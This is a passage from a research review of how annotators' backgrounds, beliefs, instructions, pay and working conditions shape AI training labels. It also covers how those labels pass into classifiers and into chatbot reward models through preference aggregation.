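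One of the largest differences was between the crowd and the experts who write the company's safety guidelines. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label for 34 percent of the 350 conversations, and in nearly all of these cases the expert judged the conversation unsafe while the crowd judged it safe. A developer who trained on the crowd's labels would therefore be using a different standard of safety from one who trained on the expert labels, even if both described their data as human safety ratings.

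*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses both sets of conversations and finds that race, gender and age affected the ratings in combination, and that their effects depended on how harmful the conversation was. A reader could not work out how many Black women took part from separate totals for women and for Black raters.

Later work found similar differences for images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares how different groups rated the safety of prompts paired with the images a model made from them. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged as biased between 24 and 28 pairs that other raters had marked safe, while white raters missed 17 that non-white raters had flagged. Women flagged most of the pairs that men flagged and some that men missed. A panel without the raters who flagged these pairs would have passed images that those raters considered harmful.

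Preferences between chatbots vary too. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Beforehand, participants scored the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89. Aligning a model with people's values averaged 54, and scores for it varied much more.

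Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, later read what the same 1,500 people had written about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, and others wanted views that experts might reject. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent did not. A coder interpreted these answers, and a second coder working independently on a tenth of them agreed only moderately, so the percentages also depend partly on who coded the answers.

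PRISM participants chose their own topics, which makes it harder to compare their ratings. Older and younger people might prefer different models only because they asked about different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) avoids this problem by giving nationally representative samples in five countries the same 60 prompts, each with three prepared answers. The answers varied in values, for example from traditional to secular. In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced answers, but a substantial share leaned clearly in each direction. An annotator's nationality would therefore leave much of this variation unexplained.

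*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two unnamed chatbots at once and chose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

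Rankings can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight change in preference could move one several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries. Participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time when asked which chatbot was better on trust, ethics and safety, so the study is much better evidence about general preference than about safety. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. They have released their data for others to check.

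POPQUORN and PRISM also recruited through Prolific, and Sap and colleagues used Mechanical Turk. These studies compare volunteers for online research, who may differ from the office and platform workers who label data for commercial models.

### How much demographics explain

"Variance explained" measures how much better we can predict people's ratings once we know something about the raters. Suppose eight people rate a comment for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The four in group A give it 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four in group B give it 2, 3, 4 and 5.

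If we know nothing about a person, our best guess is the overall average of 3. Squaring the error for each person and adding up the results gives 12. If we know the groups, we guess 2.5 for everyone in A and 3.5 for everyone in B, and the total falls to 10. The calculation is then:

variance explained = 1 − (error knowing the groups ÷ error without knowing them) = 1 − 10/12, or about 17%

The groups' averages are one point apart, a wider gap than even the one between Black and Hispanic participants in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, which was about 0.6 points. Yet knowing a person's group reduces the squared error by only a sixth, because people within each group differ so much.

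The share is usually smaller in real data. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), by Hu and Collier, finds that demographic and other background variables explain less than 10 percent of the variance in annotations for many language tasks. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets that also found that annotators' age, gender, location, income, politics and education played a limited role. Such analyses can cover only datasets that include these facts, and most datasets include no information about their annotators.

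Beliefs seem to explain more of the variation in labels. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 for racist beliefs, which amounts to about 33 percent of the variance. But that figure describes each person's average over five posts, which smooths out much of the variation in single labels, so it isn't directly comparable with Hu and Collier's.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour describes each of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators' demographics help predict their individual labels. They added components for demographic groups to a type of model that predicts how particular annotators will label toxic comments, but the predictions did not improve significantly.

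This is strong evidence that individuals differ in ways that demographics miss. Such a model can already learn a person's habits from their earlier labels, so it has less need of their age or gender. Demographics might still help with a newcomer who has no earlier labels. Maurer and colleagues list three studies in which demographic information improved predictions and two, including this one, that found no convincing evidence that it did.

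### Why groups can differ when individuals are hard to predict

Annotators' group membership can change a dataset's labels even when it explains little of the variance in individual ratings. In the example above, suppose the guidelines count any rating of 3 or more as offensive. Three of the four people in group B would then call the comment offensive, a clear majority, while group A would be tied at two each. A client who hires only from group B may therefore get different labels from one who hires only from group A.

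The real gaps are smaller. If ratings follow a bell curve, the difference Sap and colleagues found between Black and white participants means a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58 percent of the time. A difference of that size would be a poor basis for guessing what any one person thinks, but it could change many majority votes over thousands of borderline comments.

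Averages over a whole dataset can also hide differences on particular items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variance in sexism labels to the tweets. Demographics and unexplained variation share the remaining 8 percent. We would expect this if most of the tweets were plainly sexist or plainly harmless, because almost everyone would agree about them. The figure might be quite different for a set of borderline tweets.

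Gender and age had no significant effect in that study, but the odds of annotators from Africa labelling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. A small group in a sample can differ sharply from everyone else and still account for little of the total variance. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If conservative annotators rate one kind of post lower and another kind higher than other annotators do, their overall average may show no effect of politics.

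### Tasks with a settled answer

Who labels the data matters less when a clear rule determines the answer. In another task that Inel and colleagues analysed, workers sorted 20 tweets about disasters into nine categories, such as damage to buildings or offers of donations. Five different sets of workers did the task a week apart. Alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, and the majority answers did not differ significantly between rounds. All the workers came from one platform, so the results are better evidence that one worker can replace another than that nationality is irrelevant.

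*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers' political knowledge, news consumption and education did not reliably predict how closely their labels agreed with other human coding. The paper concludes that the quality of labels depends more on the text and the coding rule than on the coder. The sample was modest, so the test could have missed small effects. Agreement also measures quality only if the other coding is correct, which it may be for a factual question but not for a dispute about what is offensive.

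Groups of annotators can differ even on factual tasks. In POPQUORN's reading test, 459 people each answered ten questions by highlighting text in a passage. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with high school diplomas, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pei and Jurgens again gave annotators no personal baseline, so this result needs the same check as their findings on offensiveness. If the result holds, it shows a difference in accuracy, which a client could address by testing or training annotators, whatever their background.

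The emotions people see in a face can depend on where they live, even though naming them may seem a factual task. Inel and colleagues also examined a project in which people watched short videos of faces and chose the emotions they saw from a list of 30. Agreement was 0.50 among raters in Budapest, 0.25 in Mexico City and 0.23 in Kuala Lumpur, and the emotions they agreed on most also differed by city. A developer who assumed that each face has one correct label would have no reason to record where the raters lived.

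### What to record about annotators

Group totals are enough for some purposes, such as showing that a panel rating images for bias had no South Asian members or that nobody over 55 compared two chatbots. They are most useful when the content concerns particular groups, as in the comments where Goyal and colleagues found large gaps. The totals should include combinations such as age and gender, because separate totals can hide a combination with no members.

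A record of annotators' relevant beliefs and experience is more useful for explaining why they judged racism or political speech as they did. It might include whether someone has been a target of abuse, or thinks that hate speech does real harm. No standard questionnaire is likely to suit every task, because the characteristics that mattered varied so much between the datasets Maurer and colleagues studied. Asking workers about racist beliefs or sexuality also puts their privacy at risk.

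Only disaggregated labels can reveal a minority that nobody thought to look for. With them, a researcher can see that Dan and Eva always dissent, count the votes by a different rule, or check whether a rater gave every item the same answer. A demographic table allows none of this, however detailed it is. Each rater's identifier must stay the same throughout a project, and each rater must label enough items for a pattern to emerge. Details of how the work was organised also matter. Maurer and colleagues could not account for differences between batches because none of the four datasets they used recorded which batch an item had belonged to.

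## Do instructions, pay and working conditions change the labels?

Annotators' answers depend partly on what clients ask them and how. In several experiments, researchers gave people the same items with different guidelines, questions or screen layouts, and the labels changed, sometimes by a lot. Studies of pay have had mixed results, and most of the evidence on fatigue and time pressure is indirect.

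### Personal judgment or a written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a rule the client has written, whether or not they agree with it. A sociologist who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most projects in language technology have chosen neither. If a client gives annotators a vague definition and leaves them to interpret it, the labels will be a poor survey of annotators' opinions and an inconsistent application of the policy.

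The researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed | 93.7% | 0.78 |
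| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. One of the two labels was much more common than the other, so the descriptive group would have agreed about 67 percent of the time by chance. Its actual agreement, 73.9 percent, was only slightly higher.

The control group worked much as annotators do in many real projects, with a formal question and a definition of hate speech. Yet its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. If a paper says only that annotators "received a definition of hate speech", readers therefore cannot tell whose standard the labels reflect.

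The prescriptive group applied its rule consistently, but the rule could still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule down, because other people can then read it and object. That works only if the client publishes the rule. In 2021, the public learned of Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators because a whistleblower shared them.

Even the full guidelines may not explain a particular label. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item, so nobody can later trace a label to its guideline. In one earlier project on antisemitism, annotators did have to name the guideline that applied, so a reader who disputed a label could at least see which guideline it was based on.

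### Noticing a feature and judging a violation

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people are less willing to say that something breaks a rule than to say that it has the feature the rule bans. If an apartment building bans large dogs, for example, people may say that a dog is large but not that it breaks the rule.

They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk to judge them in one of two ways:

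- Some workers saw no rule and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any of them.
- Others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

For each item, 20 people answered questions about its features and 20 judged whether it broke the policy. On average, the questions about features produced more violations for all four policies. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. A gap of 15 to 20 points can reverse a majority vote. If 11 of 20 people ticked a forbidden feature in a meal, only 7 or 8 might say that the meal broke the policy.

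The gap was largest where people already disagreed. The two kinds of question gave significantly different results for 37.8 percent of individual meals, and for 63 percent of meals whose features were in dispute. For comments, the figure was only 3.5 percent.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the difference arose because people who read the rule also knew why they were being asked. The researchers told another group the purpose of the feature questions, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and the difference remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong answer could harm someone, whereas a wrong answer about a feature only misdescribes a picture, but they did not test that explanation directly.

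Models trained on the feature labels were also more likely than people to find violations. The researchers therefore ask developers to disclose the exact question that annotators answered. A one-word description would not be enough, because Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" for any labels about features, including, in their view, labels from both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches.

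### Examples, screens and the order of items

Guidelines usually include examples, and annotators copy them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowd workers had written the test questions after reading a few examples from each dataset's creators. Parmar and colleagues identified the most common wording in each set of examples and searched for it in the finished dataset. On average, 73 percent of the examples used that wording, and so did about 61 percent of the workers' questions.

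The instructions for a dataset about how long events last gave workers three examples, all containing "how long". Workers used that phrase in 87.6 percent of their own questions, although they could have asked for "the duration" or "how much time". In another dataset, 36 percent of the examples asked for the name of someone or something, compared with nearly 60 percent of the workers' questions.

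Some of the patterns are ordinary English. Many people would begin a question with "What is" regardless of the examples they saw, so the overall averages probably exaggerate the effect of the instructions. Parmar and colleagues found better evidence in two of the datasets, where the dominant pattern became much less common when workers received no examples.

The layout of the screen also affects the labels. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the US to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

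| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

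The layout with the highest rate of hate speech labels had a rate a quarter above the lowest. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which gave the lowest rates for both categories, is also the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. They did not treat any layout as correct. In an earlier experiment they cite, people labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came after the one on offensive language.

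Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels from different layouts and found only modest agreement on hate speech, with alphas between 0.48 and 0.60. These figures are harder to interpret because, with three people per tweet, two groups using the same layout would often have reached different majorities too.

The previous item can also influence the next label. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found in three crowdsourced datasets that annotators who had just used a label became more or less likely to use it again, and that a poor item could raise or lower the score of the one after it. If every annotator sees the items in the same order, these effects will look like agreement. A log of the order would let a researcher check for them.

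### Pay and accuracy

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested guidelines and pay in the same experiment. They asked 307 people to look at 100 photographs of building entrances and decide whether each was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. Participants received one of three sets of instructions:

- Detailed rules allowed no steps, permitted a doorstep of up to two centimetres, and required a handrail on any ramp.
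- Incomplete rules covered steps and ramps but omitted the measurement and the handrail.
- A general standard required only that a wheelchair user could get in without help.

Everyone earned £4.50. About half could earn a further £3 if they got at least eight out of ten randomly chosen photographs right.

People with the detailed rules labelled 85.6 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.8 percent for the incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for the standard. People who could earn the bonus averaged 80.1 percent, and the rest averaged 78.2 percent.

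Laux and colleagues used the detailed rules to decide which answers were correct, which gave annotators who had seen those rules an advantage. Someone who had read only the standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail, and would be marked wrong. The researchers reply that they took the rules from German building codes, that most of the photographs came from Germany, and that varied interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. This defence is fair if a client wants annotators to apply the code, but the experiment mainly shows that people match a client's definition better when the client tells them what it is.

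The bonus achieved much less. It raised pay by up to two-thirds but produced only about two more correct labels per hundred, and people took 27 percent longer over each photograph. Within the three groups, the improvement was statistically significant only for people with the detailed rules. The same researchers conclude in *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025) that AI developers have an economic incentive to improve both instructions and pay, but their experiment supports this far more strongly for instructions. It also tested a bonus on top of a flat payment for a task that took under five minutes on average, so it doesn't show how annotators work when they earn too little to live on.

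Other research on pay has had mixed results. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports an experiment in which 800 crowd workers looked for differences between pictures under four payment schemes. Workers with higher base pay found significantly more differences, perhaps because they wanted to be sure the client accepted their work. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites some earlier studies in which quality rose with pay, one in which it rose and then fell, and several in which only the speed of the work changed.

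*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, who wanted an average of at least $13.72 an hour to accept a task. One said that extremely well-paid tasks make people rush to complete as many as possible before others take them all, which suggests that very high pay might make the labels worse. Respondents said that bonuses made them try harder, but some doubted that clients would pay the bonuses. These answers are evidence of how workers understand their own behaviour, and researchers would need to compare actual labels to confirm the effects.

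Money isn't workers' only motive. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) describes an experiment in which crowd workers marked cells in images. Those who expected the client to throw their labels away were less accurate than those who knew nothing about the task's purpose. Telling workers that the task had a worthwhile purpose did not significantly improve their accuracy.

All three experiments used tasks with a correct answer. Better pay might lead an annotator to look harder for a handrail without changing which comments they find hateful, so the results may not extend to subjective labels.

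### Fatigue, time pressure and rejection

Annotators may do worse as a long project goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. The students agreed closely on the first full batch, with a kappa of 0.92, but kappa had dropped to 0.60 by the seventh batch. Reporting only the overall kappa of 0.76 would have hidden most of the decline.

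The researchers saw some signs of fatigue. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, as people might if they had stopped thinking about each tweet. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. This is weak evidence, because the average run would be about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order and someone used the three labels in the same proportions as the final dataset.

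Agreement was more closely related to when the students worked. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three had labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they had labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing delays to university deadlines. The students mostly kept pace with one another in the early batches, soon after training together, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from those of fatigue and fading memory. They could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may sometimes have discussed the tweets, which could explain why agreement was so close to perfect.

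Larger datasets offer some evidence against fatigue. According to *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), the average accuracy of long-term crowd workers declined by only 1.5 percent over their time on the task, which was not statistically significant. However, crowd workers can stop when they get tired, while someone on an eight-hour shift may not be able to. The workers also appeared to settle on a way of working that got their answers accepted. In one task, the phrases they wrote became much less varied over time, which checking accuracy alone would not reveal.

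To test time pressure directly, researchers would have to give some annotators a tight deadline and others none. Laux and colleagues set no time limit. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured the students' own pace and found no connection between speed and agreement, but choosing to work quickly is different from having to meet a quota.

Most of the evidence on rejection in these studies is also indirect. Gonzalo's and Elisabeth's experiences make it plausible that annotators learn from rejection to guess what the client wants. But interviews cannot show how many labels change as a result. Measuring that would require a controlled comparison that varies the risk of losing pay. So the evidence that guidelines change labels is much firmer than the evidence that poor working conditions do.

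### The client's categories and the annotator's judgment

Researchers disagree about whether clients or annotators influence the labels more. Miceli and colleagues found that annotators interpreted images largely as the client required. Their evidence comes from several weeks at the firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and from 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners.

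They explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that people come to accept as natural. A client turns its commercial needs into a list of categories. Annotators and their managers accept that the client is entitled to decide what the images mean. In time the categories seem like facts about the images, and choosing between them seems purely technical. Elisabeth's conclusion that the client must have been right fits this account.

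*How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a more recent interview study, focuses more on the annotators, who collect and label images for concepts related to identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. Clients expect them to be quick and objective, but client instructions have gaps, which workers fill from their own social position. If a client asked for pictures of "formal clothing" without defining it, workers in Lagos and Berlin might well choose different clothes. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that clients often have naive ideas about who the workers are and what they can do, so they may not foresee such gaps.

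The two accounts are compatible because the client decides which labels exist and the annotator chooses among them. In the task that offered "male", "female" and "other" for each face, annotators could disagree about every picture and the dataset would still contain only those three categories. Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive and control groups answered the same question, but the prescriptive group had little room for judgment within its two categories, while the control group had a great deal.

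The kind of workplace probably matters too. Miceli and colleagues studied outsourcing firms, where reviewers and managers can correct an annotator's label before it reaches the client. Many of the studies that found effects of race, politics or beliefs recruited people online and asked for their opinions. This difference probably helps explain why the client seems to have more influence over the labels in outsourcing firms and the annotator seems to have more in the online studies.

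Most studies of annotators' backgrounds could not have detected the client's influence on the labels, because they compare people who all received the same instructions and categories. Researchers can measure that influence only by changing the instructions, as Röttger and colleagues did. A finding that demographics explain 10 percent of the variation in a dataset therefore can't be used to estimate how much the labels would have differed under different guidelines.

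*Discipline and Label* (2024) suggests that task design may be the influence on labels that clients control most. But no design can remove personal judgment entirely. The paper recommends interviewing teams of annotators as they discuss what the categories mean. A record of those discussions would show which cases the guidelines didn't cover and how the annotators handled them.

### When the same person gives different answers

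Annotators may sometimes have no definite judgment to report, although we have assumed so far that they do. In experiments for *Consistency is Key* (2023), people repeated four language tasks after a delay and often gave a different answer the second time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the same doubt about the preference data used in RLHF. They draw on research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the person has no real opinion but answers anyway. In other cases people form a preference on the spot, so it depends on whatever the question brings to mind.

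Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 36 percent were, but that figure is less informative because some of those pairs really did differ in how harmful they were. Among the pairs the researchers judged to have the same meaning, 16.7 percent had ratings more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

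PRISM also contains repeated ratings of identical exchanges. One participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same short greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of such exchanges, judging 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences formed on the spot. These proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are in general, because the researchers had selected cases that were already inconsistent. Some of these cases may also have a simpler explanation, since PRISM participants often rated several models' answers side by side and a plain greeting could deserve a lower score next to a better answer.

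Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, people who were more consistent than average rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from small samples, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of the requests.

Part of this pattern may come from the scale. A person who scores nearly every request close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, because the scores have little room to vary. Randomly removing people from a small panel would also change some close votes. The 18.6 percent therefore shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but not that the remaining annotators were right. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

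Ghafouri and colleagues report that even people who had passed attention checks were inconsistent, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. The researchers accept that a model can reasonably learn from a weak preference, such as that of someone who prefers one reply in 75 percent of contexts. But they object to treating that person's answers the same as those of someone with no preference.

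Annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a description of the annotators would not have identified the unreliable answers. A client could identify them by giving each person a small share of the items twice, perhaps with different wording or in a different order, and keeping both answers. This check is impossible in most preference datasets because the same person rarely rates the same answer more than once.

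## How do annotators' judgments reach a model's outputs?

A model can learn more from annotators' answers than its developers meant to teach. Researchers showed this first with classifiers and later with chatbots. Experiments on small language models show that changing the annotators, their instructions or how developers combine their ratings changes the model's behaviour. For commercial chatbots, the evidence is mostly correlational, and some of the same behaviour could have other causes, such as the model's initial training text or the developer's rules.

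### Classifiers that recognise their annotators

The main classifier studies date from 2019, when language models were far weaker than they are now. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. A few workers had written most of each dataset. The researchers trained BERT, a Google language model, with and without a tag identifying each example's writer.

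The tag raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, but that gain could have been due to chance.

BERT could also often identify the writer from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognise each dataset's five most prolific writers and measured its success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by missed examples and false matches. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA, but it stayed below 0.5 on MNLI.

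To see whether this mattered in practice, the researchers tested BERT on questions by people who had written none of its training questions. In all five trials on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random set of questions. The new writers' questions might have been harder, so Geva and colleagues also ran a test with the prolific writers. They moved 10 to 30 percent of one person's questions into the training data, without making it larger, and tested BERT on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both of the smaller datasets, which suggests BERT's accuracy had depended on learning the person's style.

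MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples written by 380 people, showed little change. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model depended less on individual writers because the dataset is large and the work was spread more evenly. These results may not extend to ordinary labelling, because annotators who write sentences leave more clues than those who only choose labels.

A high test score can therefore partly reflect a model's familiarity with a few writers, and nobody can check for this without annotator identifiers. Geva and colleagues obtained the annotator information for MNLI and CommonsenseQA from people who had worked on those datasets. Some researchers now deliberately give models information about annotators. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several models that predict how a particular person will rate an item.

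### African American English and toxicity filters

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of Twitter posts labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 posts and the other of about 100,000. They used software to estimate, from the words in each post, the probability that it was in African American English. The higher this probability, the more likely annotators were to have labelled the post "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

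The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted false alarms, meaning posts the classifier flagged with a label the annotators had not given them.

| Training data and label | False alarms, African American English | False alarms, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second collection, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3 percent of the posts in African American English and 87.5 percent of the others. Annotators had evidently labelled most of the African American English posts offensive, so the classifier could wrongly flag nearly half of the rest and still be highly accurate on that group.

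These false alarms contradicted the annotators' own labels, so the classifier had done more than copy them. It had apparently learned to treat features of the dialect as signs of offence. It also gave new posts in African American English an average probability of 38.7 percent of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for posts in white-aligned English. This comparison assumes that posts in the two dialects are equally offensive on average, as the researchers acknowledge.

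An experiment on 1,351 of the posts tested whether annotators would judge them differently if they knew more about the author. In 42.5 percent of their answers about posts in African American English, workers who saw only the text said the post could offend someone. The share was 33.1 percent among workers who also saw the post's likely dialect. The instructions therefore caused part of the difference in labels. However, the researchers did not report training a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change would have reduced false alarms.

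Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data. Later work focused more on causes other than the annotators. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier might learn to associate the dialect with abuse even if the labels are perfect, and proposes a training method that discourages it from using signs of dialect. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers can also learn to treat the names of identity groups as signs of toxicity if those names appear too often in abusive examples.

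The choice of posts may have contributed to the false alarms in the first of Sap and colleagues' collections, because its creators had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database. Explaining the false alarms therefore requires knowing how the creators chose the posts as well as who labelled them. Changing the instructions also carries a risk. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's race can sometimes reinforce the annotators' prejudices.

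In their later study of annotators' attitudes, Sap and colleagues examined Perspective, a popular toxicity filter from Google's parent company. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs. A filter that missed hostility expressed without slurs would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that such people labelled its training data.

### From preferences to rewards

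The standard way to turn annotators' choices between chatbot answers into reward scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. A developer works backwards from the observed share p of annotators' choices that favour A:

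r(A) − r(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose people in group 1 prefer A with probability 0.9 and people in group 2 with probability 0.2. The developer pools their choices without recording who made them.

| Annotators | Share of choices for A | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% group 1, 40% group 2 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 40% group 1, 60% group 2 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 | −0.08 |
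| Everyone prefers A with probability 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 24% always choose A, 76% choose at random | 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.62 | 0.49 |

Changing the mix of the two groups from 60/40 to 40/60 makes B the favoured answer, even though no annotator's judgment has changed. The switch happens when group 1's share falls below three-sevenths, or about 43 percent.

The first, third and fourth pools give the reward model exactly the same information, though one is sharply divided and another has a mild shared preference. The remaining pool consists mostly of people with no preference, which is the problem Ghafouri and colleagues raise.

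Training can turn a small reward gap into a large difference in behaviour. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, a setting called beta controls how strongly the method holds the model to its original behaviour, and a smaller beta allows larger changes. In theory, a fully trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are:

new odds = original odds × e^(reward gap ÷ beta)

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) set beta to 0.1 in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. At that value, a model that originally gave A and B equally often would give A about 99 percent of the time after training on the 60/40 mix and about 31 percent after training on the 40/60 mix, although annotators' support for A differs by only 14 percentage points between the two. Actual training involves many possible answers and rarely reaches this theoretical endpoint, so these figures illustrate the direction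 of the effect better than its size.

Aggregation can widen the gap further. Suppose the developer asks three randomly chosen people from the 60/40 mix about each comparison and keeps only the majority choice. A then wins about 68 percent of comparisons instead of 62 percent, and the reward gap grows from 0.49 to 0.74. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research on a related problem, in which models trained on aggregated preferences receive the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators largely agreed or were split.

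### Hidden context

In the example, group membership affects the choices but is missing from the data the reward model learns from. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. It may be the annotator's identity, the instructions or the day of the week.

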